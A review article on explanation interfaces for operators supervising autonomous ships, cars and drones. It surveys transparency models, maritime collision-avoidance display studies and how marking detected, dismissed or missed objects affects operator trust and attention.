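# Explanation interfaces for autonomous systems: showing operators which objects the system has considered and what it plans to do

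## What the operator has to decide, and what a display can add

An explanation interface is a display that shows the operator, the person supervising an autonomous system, which objects the system has considered, what it is about to do and, in some designs, why. Engineers build these displays for ships, road vehicles, drones and ground robots that work out their own course. The operator can accept, change or stop the system's plan, which is the action or route it will carry out unless the operator intervenes.

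*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes the operator's work as supervisory control. The operator watches the system, receives feedback from it and tells it what to do next, but does not steer by hand. Armed forces would like one operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles at once. Bhaskara warns that the extra demand on attention can make operators less aware of what is happening, too reliant on the system, or out of practice. Operators are also unsure why a complex system proposes a particular course of action, and some then doubt sound plans.

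Most plans need no correction, since a system that was often wrong would be unlikely to enter service. The operator therefore spends most of a shift agreeing with the system. The occasional wrong plan is displayed in the same way as the right ones, and the operator may have only seconds to notice that it is wrong.

### An invented example with four vessels

In an invented example, an autonomous cargo ship has four other vessels nearby: a ferry crossing from the right, a tanker ahead on a similar course, a yacht off to the left, and a small fishing boat farther out on the right. The operator, in a control room ashore, can see all four on radar. The display puts rings around the ferry, the tanker and the yacht to show that the system has considered them, but the fishing boat has no ring. The display also draws the ship's plan, which is to turn to starboard (to the right) in thirty seconds and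 pass behind the ferry.

Here, "considered" means that data about the object entered the calculation that produced the plan, whether or not the plan does anything about that object. The missing ring has at least two explanations. The system may have missed the fishing boat because the sensors never picked it up or the software discarded its echo as noise from the waves, so the route calculation treated that patch of water as empty. Or the sensors may have tracked the boat, but a filter dropped it before the route calculation began because it was too distant and too slow to matter.

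If the system dismissed the boat for good reason, the plan is sound, and an operator who stops it loses time that the ship needs to clear the ferry. If the system missed the boat, the turn may take the ship towards it. Even then the plan might be safe by luck, so an unmarked vessel is not enough reason to reject a plan. The rings help the operator see where to look more closely, but not whether to accept the turn.

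### How the decision can go wrong

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts the possible results by whether the automation is right and how the operator responds to its plan. Letting the plan run counts as accepting it. There are five results rather than four because the operator can change a plan as well as refuse it.

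| The plan is | The operator | Result | State of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | accepts it | Proper use (a hit) | Calibrated |
| Right | overrides it | Disuse (a miss) | Distrust |
| Wrong | overrides it and adjusts correctly | Proper disuse (a correct rejection) | Calibrated |
| Wrong | accepts it | Misuse (a false alarm) | Overtrust |
| Wrong | overrides it and adjusts badly | Error | Error |

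The words in brackets come from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell one kind of case from another. "False alarm" here means that the operator has agreed to a wrong plan, which makes it an awkward name, since no alarm sounds. In the last row, the operator rightly refuses the turn to starboard but then orders a turn to port that brings the ship across the ferry's bow. Spotting a bad plan and finding a better one are separate skills, and a display may help with only one.

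In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. They attributed disuse mostly to false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. In the narrower case of an operator with a plan on the screen, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting right advice.

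Outside the laboratory, operators have relied on automation both too much and too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

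Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system instead of checking its output against other evidence. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of work at the same army laboratory, treats it as a form of overtrust and names three conditions that encourage it: a highly reliable system, an inexperienced operator and a heavy workload. Because reliability encourages the bias, improving a system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Chen and colleagues divide errors of overreliance into two kinds. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks a problem because the system gave no alert, as when the operator of the cargo ship never looks at the fishing boat. In an error of commission, the operator follows the system despite signs that it is wrong, as when the radar shows the boat directly in the path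 of the turn and the operator accepts the turn anyway.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from that attitude. They add two finer measures: resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

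Specificity matters most for the decision in the control room. Suppose the ship's plans are right 19 times in 20. An operator who believes the system is 95 per cent reliable has well-calibrated trust in it overall, but could still accept all twenty plans, including the bad one. To catch the bad plan, the operator has to trust it less than the others. An overall reliability figure gives the operator no reason to do so, but a display that showed how the system arrived at that plan might.

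### Situation awareness and the SAT model

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. IEEE's reference page *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher. Her three levels are perception, comprehension and projection. An operator has reached all three for a ferry after perceiving it on the right, comprehending that its course crosses the ship's, and projecting that the two will meet in six minutes.

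The operator of an autonomous ship needs a second kind of awareness as well, of the system itself. Chen and colleagues proposed their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, to describe what a display must supply for that. An agent, in this literature, is a robot or program that acts on its own towards a goal. Transparency is how far the interface lets the operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model sorts the information into three levels:

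- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For the cargo ship this is the drawn turn to starboard and its purpose, to pass behind the ferry.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, with the constraints the agent took into account. The display might show that the ferry forces a change of course and that the yacht rules out a turn to port.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those projections. An example would be a predicted passing distance from each vessel, with a margin of error.

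Chen and colleagues order their levels as Endsley does. In her account each level of awareness builds on the one below, but they describe theirs as separate aspects, and a display need not have all of them. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough, so a designer could leave out level 2. The invented case shows a possible risk of doing so. A display with levels 1 and 3 would show the turn and a safe predicted distance from the ferry, the tanker and the yacht. If the system had missed the fishing boat, the display would show no predicted distance for it, and whether the operator noticed would depend on how conspicuous the designer had made its absence.

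It is also unclear which level the rings belong to. As constraints on the plan, considered objects fit level 2. But *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment in which researchers applied the model to a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, and they put the robot's perception of its surroundings in level 1. Both placements are reasonable, because "the sensors detected this boat" and "this boat affected the route" are different facts. An operator needs both to know whether the system missed the fishing boat or dismissed it, and a single ring can show only one. Uncertainty is similarly hard to place. The model puts it with the projections of level 3, but the squad robot's display also showed how uncertain the robot's information about its current surroundings was, and the researchers tested that as a separate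 addition.

The 2018 review extends the model to two-way communication. If the display shows that a plan depends on three constraints, an operator with an intelligence report that the agent lacks can tell the agent to ignore one of them and plan again. The operator can thus change a plan without designing a new one under time pressure.

### Two other ways to divide the information

A year before the SAT model, Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, took a broader view of transparency. He objected that earlier work had mostly reduced it to explaining odd behaviour or reporting reliability, and he listed four models that a robotic system should convey to people. The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the general principles on which it acts, including whether it can override a human order. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors.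 For example, an operator who knows that a rescue robot is checking a victim for signs of life will understand why it has hovered over one spot for so long. The analytical model covers how the robot makes decisions, and the environment model covers its picture of terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

Lyons then added two subjects that the original SAT model leaves out, both about the robot's information on the human. The teamwork model sets out who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue, so a robot might offer to take on more tasks when the operator is overloaded.

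He also separates what people should learn in training from what they should see on a screen. Training suits the system's purpose and the principles of its analysis, which change little from hour to hour. Two operators with different training could see the same missing ring on the same display and reasonably make different decisions. One who had learned that the cargo ship's sensors often lose small wooden boats in rough seas would suspect that the sensors had missed the boat, while one who knew only about the distance filter would assume that the system had dismissed it.

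The oldest of the three schemes, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), was instead meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to fully. On the cargo ship, sensors find the vessels, software predicts which of them will come close, a planner picks the turn, and an autopilot moves the rudder.

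This scheme doesn't directly address displays, but it separates the explanations for the fishing boat better than either of the others. A miss is a failure to acquire information, while a dismissal is a result of the analysis. The boat may also have entered the planner's calculation and been outweighed by the danger from the ferry, which belongs to the decision stage, and in that case it should have had a ring. A designer who gave each stage its own group of display items, or information layer, could let the operator see which stage the fishing boat had reached.

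Each scheme leaves many decisions to the designer. The four stages show where information arises in the system, but the designer must still choose which of it an operator needs. Lyons names the subjects and warns that too much information, or a display that is hard to read, may confuse and frustrate people. A follow-up paper by Lyons and Havig left open how to represent the information. The SAT model comes closest to specifying a screen, but it does not fix how many items each level should hold. Bhaskara reviewed the experiments up to 2017 and concluded that they gave no clear answer on how much information to show or what type. Sorting information into levels or stages also does not establish that it is true. A ring around the ferry is level 2 information whether or not the system included the ferry in its calculation.

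### Two expectations about fuller displays

The case for fuller displays rests on the hope that operators will catch errors. Chen and colleagues' goal is a high rate of acceptance when the automation is right and a high rate of refusal when it is wrong. They say explicitly that trust should not simply rise with transparency, because a display that shows a system to be unreliable should reduce people's trust in it. On this view, the operator would see the unmarked fishing boat, compare it with the planned turn, and stop the ship.

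The opposite expectation is that more information makes the system more persuasive. It rests on Lee and See's claim that operators tend to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand and which seem capable of achieving their goals. But a display can make a system seem capable when it isn't. Three neat rings and a smooth curve behind the ferry look just as careful when the system has missed the fourth vessel. A fuller display also takes longer to read, which leaves less time for looking at the sea. Lee and See also caution that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust.

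Both expectations are that operators will accept more of the right plans with a fuller display. They differ on wrong plans, and a test that reports only the overall share of correct decisions can hide the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators judge 100 plans, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. With a plain display they accept 80 per cent of the right plans and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which makes 78 correct decisions. A fuller display that helps them catch errors might change those rates to 90 and 20 per cent, for 89 correct decisions. One that only persuades them to accept more plans might change the rates to 90 and 50 per cent, for 86. Judged by the overall share, both look like clear improvements on the plain display, but with the second, operators accept five wrong plans instead of four.

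## Choosing what to show: a worked case from ship collision avoidance

The schemes for sorting information leave the designer to choose which items to show. Koen van de Merwe of DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, worked through that choice with colleagues for software that keeps a ship clear of other vessels while an operator supervises it, possibly from ashore. They published the intermediate steps as well as the displays, so a reader can trace why each item is there. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation built from five of the team's articles, covers all the work, from interviews with navigators to a controlled experiment. In shipping, a target is any vessel or object that a ship tracks.

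### What a supervisor needs to know

The team first studied how navigators do the job today, observing and interviewing 11 of them at work and using the international collision regulations (COLREGs) as a reference. They used goal-directed task analysis, which starts with a person's goals, then lists the decisions those goals require, and then the information needed for each decision. In the April talk *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, van de Merwe (2023) also listed ship procedures, traffic situations and case studies as sources, with expert workshops to check the results.

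In the invented example of the cargo ship, a navigator on the bridge has to decide whether the ship will collide with the ferry, which vessel must give way and what manoeuvre to make. The first decision depends on the ferry's position, course and speed, and on the distance at the closest point of approach (CPA), where the two ships will be nearest to each other. Once software makes these decisions, the operator ashore instead needs to know whether the system has detected the ferry, which rule it is applying and whether its turn leaves enough room. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) analysed both the conventional and the supervised task, and concluded in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that adequate supervision requires insight into how the system processes information.

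The task analysis listed what the system should make available, but it did not rank the items or help the team decide which to leave out, how much to show, or when. The team expected that showing everything at once would overload the operator, while showing a few isolated items would not give the full picture of the system's reasoning. What an operator needs also changes with the traffic.

### Starting from the decision

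The team grouped the list by the four stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model, which was meant to guide decisions about which functions to automate. Van de Merwe proposed also using the model to decide which information to disclose, and renamed the stages to suit a ship.

| Stage in the general model | Name for collision avoidance | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Condition detection | Detected objects |
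| Analysing it | Condition analysis | Risk picture |
| Selecting a decision | Action planning | Planned actions |
| Carrying out the action | Action control | Execution of the actions |

The table follows the data from sensors to rudder, but Van de Merwe and colleagues began their display design with the third row, the decision and planned action, and worked upwards. They reasoned that an operator first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, and the decision and planned action show this most directly. An operator who wants to know how the system reached its decision can then look at the analysis, and after that at the input data. The last row needs no further explanation, because at that stage the system only carries out what it has already decided.

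They offered this order as a plausible starting point. It suits an operator who agrees with the system most of the time and can read the plan, find it sensible and move on. Working backwards from the decision helps most when the operator can tell from the plan that something is wrong. It suits the case of the undetected fishing boat less well, because the planned track gives the operator no particular reason to look further.

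### Three displays of one head-on meeting

The team drew the result as three versions of a radar screen, each showing more than the last. In all three, the supervised ship is in the centre and another ship is approaching head-on.

The first version has only the decision layer. A line shows the ship's planned track over its next three six-minute manoeuvring steps, or 18 minutes in total. The label "GW" beside the ship means that the system plans to give way. A panel to the left of the radar picture lists the current and next actions, including speed. From these, an operator can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard to let the other ship pass. The team proposed this as the minimum for understanding the system's decision.

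The second version adds the system's analysis. The approaching ship turns red because the system predicts it will come closer than the minimum passing distance. Another target turns orange because the system has treated it as important to the avoidance manoeuvre, although it is not the one on a collision course. Short codes next to the targets show the type of encounter and vessel, such as "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. An indicator around the supervised ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre within one six-minute step. Tables at the side give further details of the targets and list the variables the system used to work out a safe speed.

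Red and orange rings mark two different reasons for considering an object, which a single kind of ring would not distinguish. The orange target matters because of what the ship is about to do. An operator who preferred a different turn would want to know about that target before ordering the turn, and the manoeuvrability indicator serves the same purpose. Both could help with the second half of the operator's task, which is finding a better plan after rejecting a bad one.

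In the third version, every detected target has a green circle and an initial classification, and the side tables report the status of the sensors. This version would help most with the fishing boat. If the operator can see the boat's echo on the radar but it has no green circle, the system has probably not detected it as a target. If it has a green circle but no red or orange, the system detected the boat and did not single it out as relevant. The first two versions do not distinguish these cases. The designers added the information that would reveal a missed object in the last layer, so an operator who sees only the minimum display will not have it.

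Five navigators took part in the workshops that shaped these displays. In the final workshop, two navigators with an average of 12 years' experience thought aloud as they viewed five traffic situations on the screen. The researchers asked them how they believed the system would resolve each situation, and deliberately did not ask how they would resolve it themselves. This is a sensible way to test whether a symbol is legible, but it also means that the team refined the displays to make the system's intentions clear, which is easier than helping someone judge those intentions.

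### What 34 navigators understood

The experiment followed a year later. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system. The researchers created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. When they drew up candidate situations in 2023, they had defined a situation as complex if obstacles ruled out some of the ship's manoeuvres. They also varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs, using four levels of transparency.

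Navigators had better situation awareness with more transparent displays, and their mental workload did not increase. But they took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic worsened situation awareness, workload and comprehension time at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled its effect on the second level of situation awareness, which here meant comprehending the system's reasoning.

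Showing the system's reasoning helped people understand it even in complex traffic, which is useful for a designer to know because operators would probably want an explanation most in those conditions. But the reasoning also slowed the navigators down. Chen and colleagues had suggested leaving it out when time is short, and van de Merwe and colleagues likewise warn developers to take care in time-critical applications. In a crowded strait, the traffic can be complex and the time short, which gives a designer reason both to show the reasoning and to leave it out.

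The workload result is reassuring, although earlier experiments were less consistent. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the team's earlier review of 17 articles, describes an eye-tracking study in which people looked at the displays for longer as transparency increased. In another study, people reported a higher workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, mainly because they scored physical demand higher. The researchers suspected that the extra reading had felt like physical effort. Other studies found no difference in workload, or a reduction. The navigators in the ship experiment may have handled the additional information by taking more time, which a real encounter would not always allow.

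None of these measures shows whether a navigator would have stopped a wrong plan. Suppose the display shows a 12-degree turn to starboard to avoid the ship marked in red. A navigator who can say what their own ship will do and which ship it is avoiding has fully understood the plan, even if 12 degrees is not enough. To find out whether a display helps people catch errors, researchers have to include plans they know are wrong and record whether people accept them.

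The dissertation concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision. "Prerequisite" seems right, because an operator who has misread the plan cannot judge it well. The experiment does not show how much safer supervision becomes when the operator reads the plan correctly. Van de Merwe had listed several open problems in the 2023 talk. One was how to tell whether the human or the system performs better in a given case, which affects when the operator should accept the plan and when to intervene. Another was whether the operator should have to notice that the system has left the conditions it was designed for, or whether the system should report this itself. He also noted, following Endsley, that transparency has little effect when the operator has no means of control.

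### Layers that look ahead

A related project tested a different set of layers and got a more mixed result. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) used labels, diagrams and simulations to visualise different aspects of an operation. Van de Merwe was a co-author, so the two projects are not fully independent. Nautical students and licensed navigators tried the layers in a simulator, and the researchers measured their satisfaction with the layers and their situation awareness. To measure awareness, they used the situation awareness global assessment technique, in which the experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the screens and asks people what is happening.

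Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, the third level of situation awareness. This fits the choice to begin with the planned track. Van de Merwe and colleagues classified that track as a decision because of where it arises in the system, but it shows the operator where the ship plans to go over the next 18 minutes. Both projects give some support to making the ship's future position easy to see.

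Preference is weak evidence of performance, however, and the layers did not improve situation awareness evenly across its three levels. Madsen and colleagues also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. When the plan is wrong, passivity could lead to misuse, particularly if a clear simulation of the coming manoeuvre makes the outcome look settled. The researchers call for a better balance between how much information the display shows and how much the user can take in.

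### Giving one reason, or explaining beforehand

Madsen and Brandsæter also worked with Jose and colleagues on *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), which tried to show less of the system's reasoning and choose it better. The display uses what they call contrastive explanations, which compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative and give one reason why the system chose its own. They used van de Merwe's layers as their model and placed the comparison in the action-planning stage.

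The reason comes from the planner's calculations. The planner tries out many trajectories, gives each a total penalty and proposes the one with the lowest total. The total is the sum of seven penalties for such things as the risk of collision, breaches of the collision regulations and departures from the original course and speed. The explanation software compares the proposed manoeuvre with the alternative and finds the penalty that the proposed manoeuvre reduces most. It then converts that penalty into something a navigator would recognise, such as the distance at the closest point of approach or the number of a rule.

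Suppose, with invented figures, that the proposed turn has a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the original course, a total of 5. Staying on course has a penalty of 12, all for collision risk. The turn has the lower total, and its largest advantage is in collision risk, so the display gives a safer passing distance as the reason for turning. The display never gives the penalty for leaving the course as a reason against the turn, because the method selects only from penalties on which the proposal does better. An explanation of this kind therefore always supports the system's plan. A navigator can recover part of the missing information from a table on the same display, which lists the course and speed for the proposal and both alternatives. One alternative is the original route. For the other, the researchers handpicked the type of manoeuvre that a seafarer would be likely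 to consider, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed.

The software simulates the traffic ahead in five-second steps until it finds the first moment when the planner would depart from the autopilot's course or speed. It gives the explanation before that moment so the operator has time to read it.

Four experienced officers each judged four simulated encounters and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. The results suggest that the explanations helped them understand the system's objectives, especially when several vessels were nearby. The explanations could also increase workload, and Jose and colleagues suggest offering them on demand or only in certain situations. Four officers can show whether a design is promising, but they are far too few to measure whether people accept good plans and decline bad ones. The simulation also gave the system perfect knowledge of the other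 vessels' positions, so it could not have missed the fishing boat.

Some of the explanation can come before the operator starts work, as Lyons had proposed. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this in two online experiments in which students did a simplified ship task. In the first, 72 psychology undergraduates steered a ship past another with help from an automated aid. Sixteen seconds into each trial, the aid recommended a direction, and the student then had eight seconds to choose a turn. The aid was wrong in 4 of the 32 trials that called for a turn, so it was 87.5 per cent reliable. Beforehand, the students learned that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the collision regulations, and that it was imperfect, but not how often it failed.

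In an earlier study with a similar aid, people followed its advice 71 per cent of the time, well below its reliability. They followed it less often when it recommended a left turn, which goes against the rule of turning right to pass behind the other ship. Pharmer and colleagues found higher compliance and safer manoeuvres after the fuller instructions. But they had also changed the aid, whose earlier version did not factor the collision regulations into its recommendations, to give the regulations the same weight as safety and efficiency. The students may have complied more because they understood the aid, or because its advice now agreed more often with the rules they had just learned.

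The second experiment instead displayed the aid's confidence in each recommendation on screen to half the participants, but this brought no benefit. People also followed the aid less on harder problems, apparently because it made more mistakes there and they trusted it less. The lack of benefit from confidence ratings is a reason to test such items before relying on them, even when they seem obvious choices because they could show the operator which plans to doubt.

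The aid was usually right, so following it more often would have improved the students' results in the first experiment even if they had become no better at spotting its errors.

### Experienced officers and the choice of moment

Navigators who can already read the traffic may have little use for an explanation of a correct plan. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students and received 66 completed responses, about half from captains or officers of the watch. The survey presented a simple encounter, then a more ambiguous one with four additional vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. For each, respondents saw chart images and described what they would do. They then saw the same encounter with a simulated assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced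 that decision.

Most respondents found the output easy to understand, but they tended to disagree that it had changed their intentions (median 2 on a scale from 1 to 5). Their trust in the assistant was also much the same in both encounters. These results are weak evidence against the explanations, because the assistant was always right and the respondents' own answers generally matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their plans. The study would have tested the explanations better if the assistant had sometimes been wrong, or if the encounters had been hard enough for the officers to make mistakes themselves.

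The written comments are more useful to a designer. Respondents worried that failed sensors, jamming or false GPS signals could lead the assistant to a wrong decision. Showing detected objects and sensor status addresses that worry, unlike showing scores for speed and rudder, but van de Merwe and colleagues put the input layer, which contains this information, last. Respondents also feared that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves. If that happened, fewer operators would be able to notice when an input looked wrong.

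One way to meet these competing needs is to vary the display with the situation. Van de Merwe and colleagues observed that the right amount of information may depend on the complexity of the traffic, the degree of human oversight and the time left to intervene. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) develop this idea in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. They reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated vessels, published between 2015 and March 2025, and found that the risk of unsafe human actions was concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Operators are likely to be short of time in both situations, and the 2024 experiment suggests that they would take longer to understand the plan if the display included a layer of reasoning.

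Their review also separates two kinds of remote supervisor. One evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take control, while the other stays on standby until the system asks for help. One display seems unlikely to suit both. The first supervisor has to find faults that the system has not reported, and so needs easy access to its analysis and inputs. The second joins in the middle of a problem and needs to see the current plan and the time remaining first.

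Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates the operator's state in real time and uses the estimate to adjust what it explains and when. The proposal addresses a conflict between the studies, but it would add another automated decision for the operator to understand. If the software hid the input layer because it estimated that the operator was overloaded, the green circles would disappear from every target, and an operator who did not know why might think the system had lost track of the targets. The display would need to show which layers it had hidden.

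## Showing which objects the system has considered

A ring around a vessel or a box around a car is either present or absent, so it can divide objects into only two groups. But the system may have handled an object in any of at least five ways. The table assumes a display that draws a ring around every object whose data the system used to calculate the plan.

| State of the object | What happened in the system | What the operator sees |
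|---|---|---|
| Detected and used | The sensors found it and the planner took it into account | A ring |
| Detected and dismissed | The sensors found it, but a filter removed it before the planner ran | No ring |
| Misclassified | The sensors found it, but the software got its type or size wrong | A ring, perhaps with a wrong label |
| Missed | The system has no record of it | No ring |
| Reported though absent | The system has a record of something that isn't there | A ring around nothing |

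An operator cannot tell whether the system missed an object without a ring or detected it and dismissed it, as with the fishing boat in the four-vessel example. A designer could ring every detected object, as the most detailed of the ship displays does, but a ring would then no longer show that the object affected the plan.

Misclassification is harder to notice than the table suggests. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which describes software that rechecks a self-driving car's view of the road, gives examples from recorded drives. In one, the first pass missed a car parked partly in the lane with a person at its open boot, and the system planned to keep the same speed. In another, the first pass put one oversized box around several distant vehicles, and the system planned to brake hard. The braking stopped when the software replaced the large box with one for each vehicle. A supervisor who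 checked only that every vehicle was inside a box would have found the missed car but not the cause of the braking.

The display can also lag behind changes in an object's state. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car stopped ahead of an automated vehicle. A detector looks for the car in each image, and a tracker keeps a record of it from one image to the next. The tracker loses the car only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the display took its boxes from the tracker, the car would keep its box through most of the failure. At an assumed ten images a second, the box would disappear half a second before the crash became unavoidable or occurred, too late for a supervisor to do much.

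*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that leave out a hazard they could otherwise report because their assigned task is about something else. It uses this to explain why a driving model set to follow the lane and the vehicle ahead underreports unusual hazards. These hazards fit neither "missed" nor "dismissed", because the model may have had enough information to mark them but its task didn't require it to.

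### How people interpret a missing mark

People seem to assume that a system has missed any object it leaves unmarked. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, expected this when they designed a display that coloured the objects an automated car had detected, and one of their results supports that expectation.

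In one study, 32 people watched five videos of the same simulated ride through a city, each about 50 seconds long. One video had no colouring. The other four coloured objects either on a tablet in the car or directly on the windscreen, using augmented reality (AR), which overlays graphics on a person's view of the world. Some versions coloured only pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and others coloured signposts too. Participants rated the car as worse at recognising static objects when the windscreen display left signposts uncoloured, although the ride was the same.

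The designers had chosen not to colour the signposts, but participants took the missing colour as a fault in the car. An operator who made the same inference about a vessel the system had dismissed might stop a sound plan, which would be disuse.

### Separating dismissed objects from missed ones

The most direct remedy is to add a second kind of mark for dismissed objects, much as the colour-coded ship displays distinguish detected targets from relevant ones. The more objects the system dismisses, the more these marks clutter the screen. If it detects 60 objects near a port and uses six, rings for the considered objects add six marks, and marks for the dismissed ones add another 54, most of them on objects that the operator can safely ignore.

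How much marking objects clutters the display probably depends on the kind of mark. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) showed 216 people a video of a real ride through a busy city centre, with different graphics for different groups. Adding predictions of where other road users would go raised ratings of visual clutter from 2.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. They report no such effect from colouring the detected objects. Arrows and symbols for predicted movement may therefore burden viewers more than colouring does, at least when they only have to watch.

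In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), one operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group explored an area, compared possible sites and moved to the best one, then repeated the process from there. Coloured outlines showed which sites a group had explored and currently favoured, which it had explored but did not currently favour, and which it had abandoned. An operator who thought a group was neglecting a good site could order more drones to investigate it.

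The researchers compared a version that drew every drone with one that drew each group as a single icon, with 28 operators using each. While the operators worked, the researchers asked them questions such as which groups were investigating a particular site. When the drones could reach a decision by themselves, operators who saw the icons answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly, against 65 per cent for those who saw every drone. When the operators had to make the final choice, those who saw the icons chose slightly better sites, with an average value of 92.2 against 89.5 on a scale from 67 to 100.

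Removing 800 drones from the screen did not reduce the area covered by graphics, because operators with the icons left more information windows open. Graphics filled about 31 per cent of the icon display and 30 per cent of the other. More than half of the questions depended on information in those windows, so the extra windows probably helped. The groups of operators came from different universities, which weakens the comparison. Both versions had the outlines, so the comparison also doesn't show how much the outlines contributed. The display could show an operator which sites a group of drones had turned down, but not which sites every drone had missed.

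A list of dismissed objects keeps the picture clear, but the operator has to look away from the scene and match each row to an object. In *Head Up versus Head Down* (2003), Yeh, Merlo and colleagues ran two experiments weighing the clutter of graphics over the forward view against the effort of looking down at a handheld display. Colley and colleagues found a similar problem in the 2021 driving study, where mental load was higher with the tablet than with the windscreen. Colouring signposts as well as road users raised the windscreen's usability score from 74 to 78 out of 100 but slightly lowered the tablet's, from 64 to 63. The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of matching the tablet to the surroundings. An operator looking for a missed vessel would have to check every vessel in view against the list, because the missed one has no row.

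Instead of marking individual objects, an interface can show the area that the sensors cover. A shaded sector could warn the operator that the radar is blocked on one side. This adds little to the display, but it does not reveal objects that the system missed within the covered area, and the operator must know what the warning means. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) gives a reason for caution from lane-keeping systems in production cars, which report whether they have detected the lane markings. They reported "not detected" in about 17 per cent of seconds with another vehicle ahead and 24 per cent without one. But these reports were not consistently more frequent when markings were harder to see, and most of the variation was between car models. A driver who had learned what the indicator meant in one car could therefore misread it in another. The study concerns lane markings, but someone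 supervising several vehicle models could face the same problem with an indicator for objects.

It may be better to show only the places where a missed object would matter. The software in *Check Your Blind Spots* adds hypothetical objects to the planner's calculation to find where a real one could change the car's action, then re-examines the corresponding parts of the image. An operator's display could shade the same areas. In the four-vessel example, it would shade only the water the ship is about to turn through. The operator would still have to look for an unmarked boat, but in a smaller area.

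### How marks steer attention

A mark also affects where people look. Psychologists have studied this in experiments where participants search for an object, called the target, and symbols called cues point to it.

In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for targets camouflaged in the terrain. The display cued only some of the targets, and the cues were either always right or right 75 per cent of the time. The terrain appeared at two levels of realism. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) describes a related experiment in which 16 military personnel did a terrain association task while they searched, and half of them navigated actively.

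In a dissertation on the same questions, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect Yeh calls attentional tunnelling. The effect was weaker when the cues were only partly reliable. People then detected more of the unexpected targets that appeared together with a cued object, presumably because they had learned that they could not rely on the cues alone. Reliable systems encourage automation bias in much the same way.

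People can also follow a wrong cue. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested several AR cues that were not always right. The 56 participants looked at an object and then had to find it among 48 objects in a room. As the title indicates, the cues made searches fast and accurate, but people could find wrong cues too compelling.

Tunnelling would draw a supervisor's attention to the ringed objects, which the system already knows about. The supervisor can add most by noticing an object that the system has missed, but rings around the ferry, the tanker and the yacht could make the fishing boat less noticeable than on a plain radar screen.

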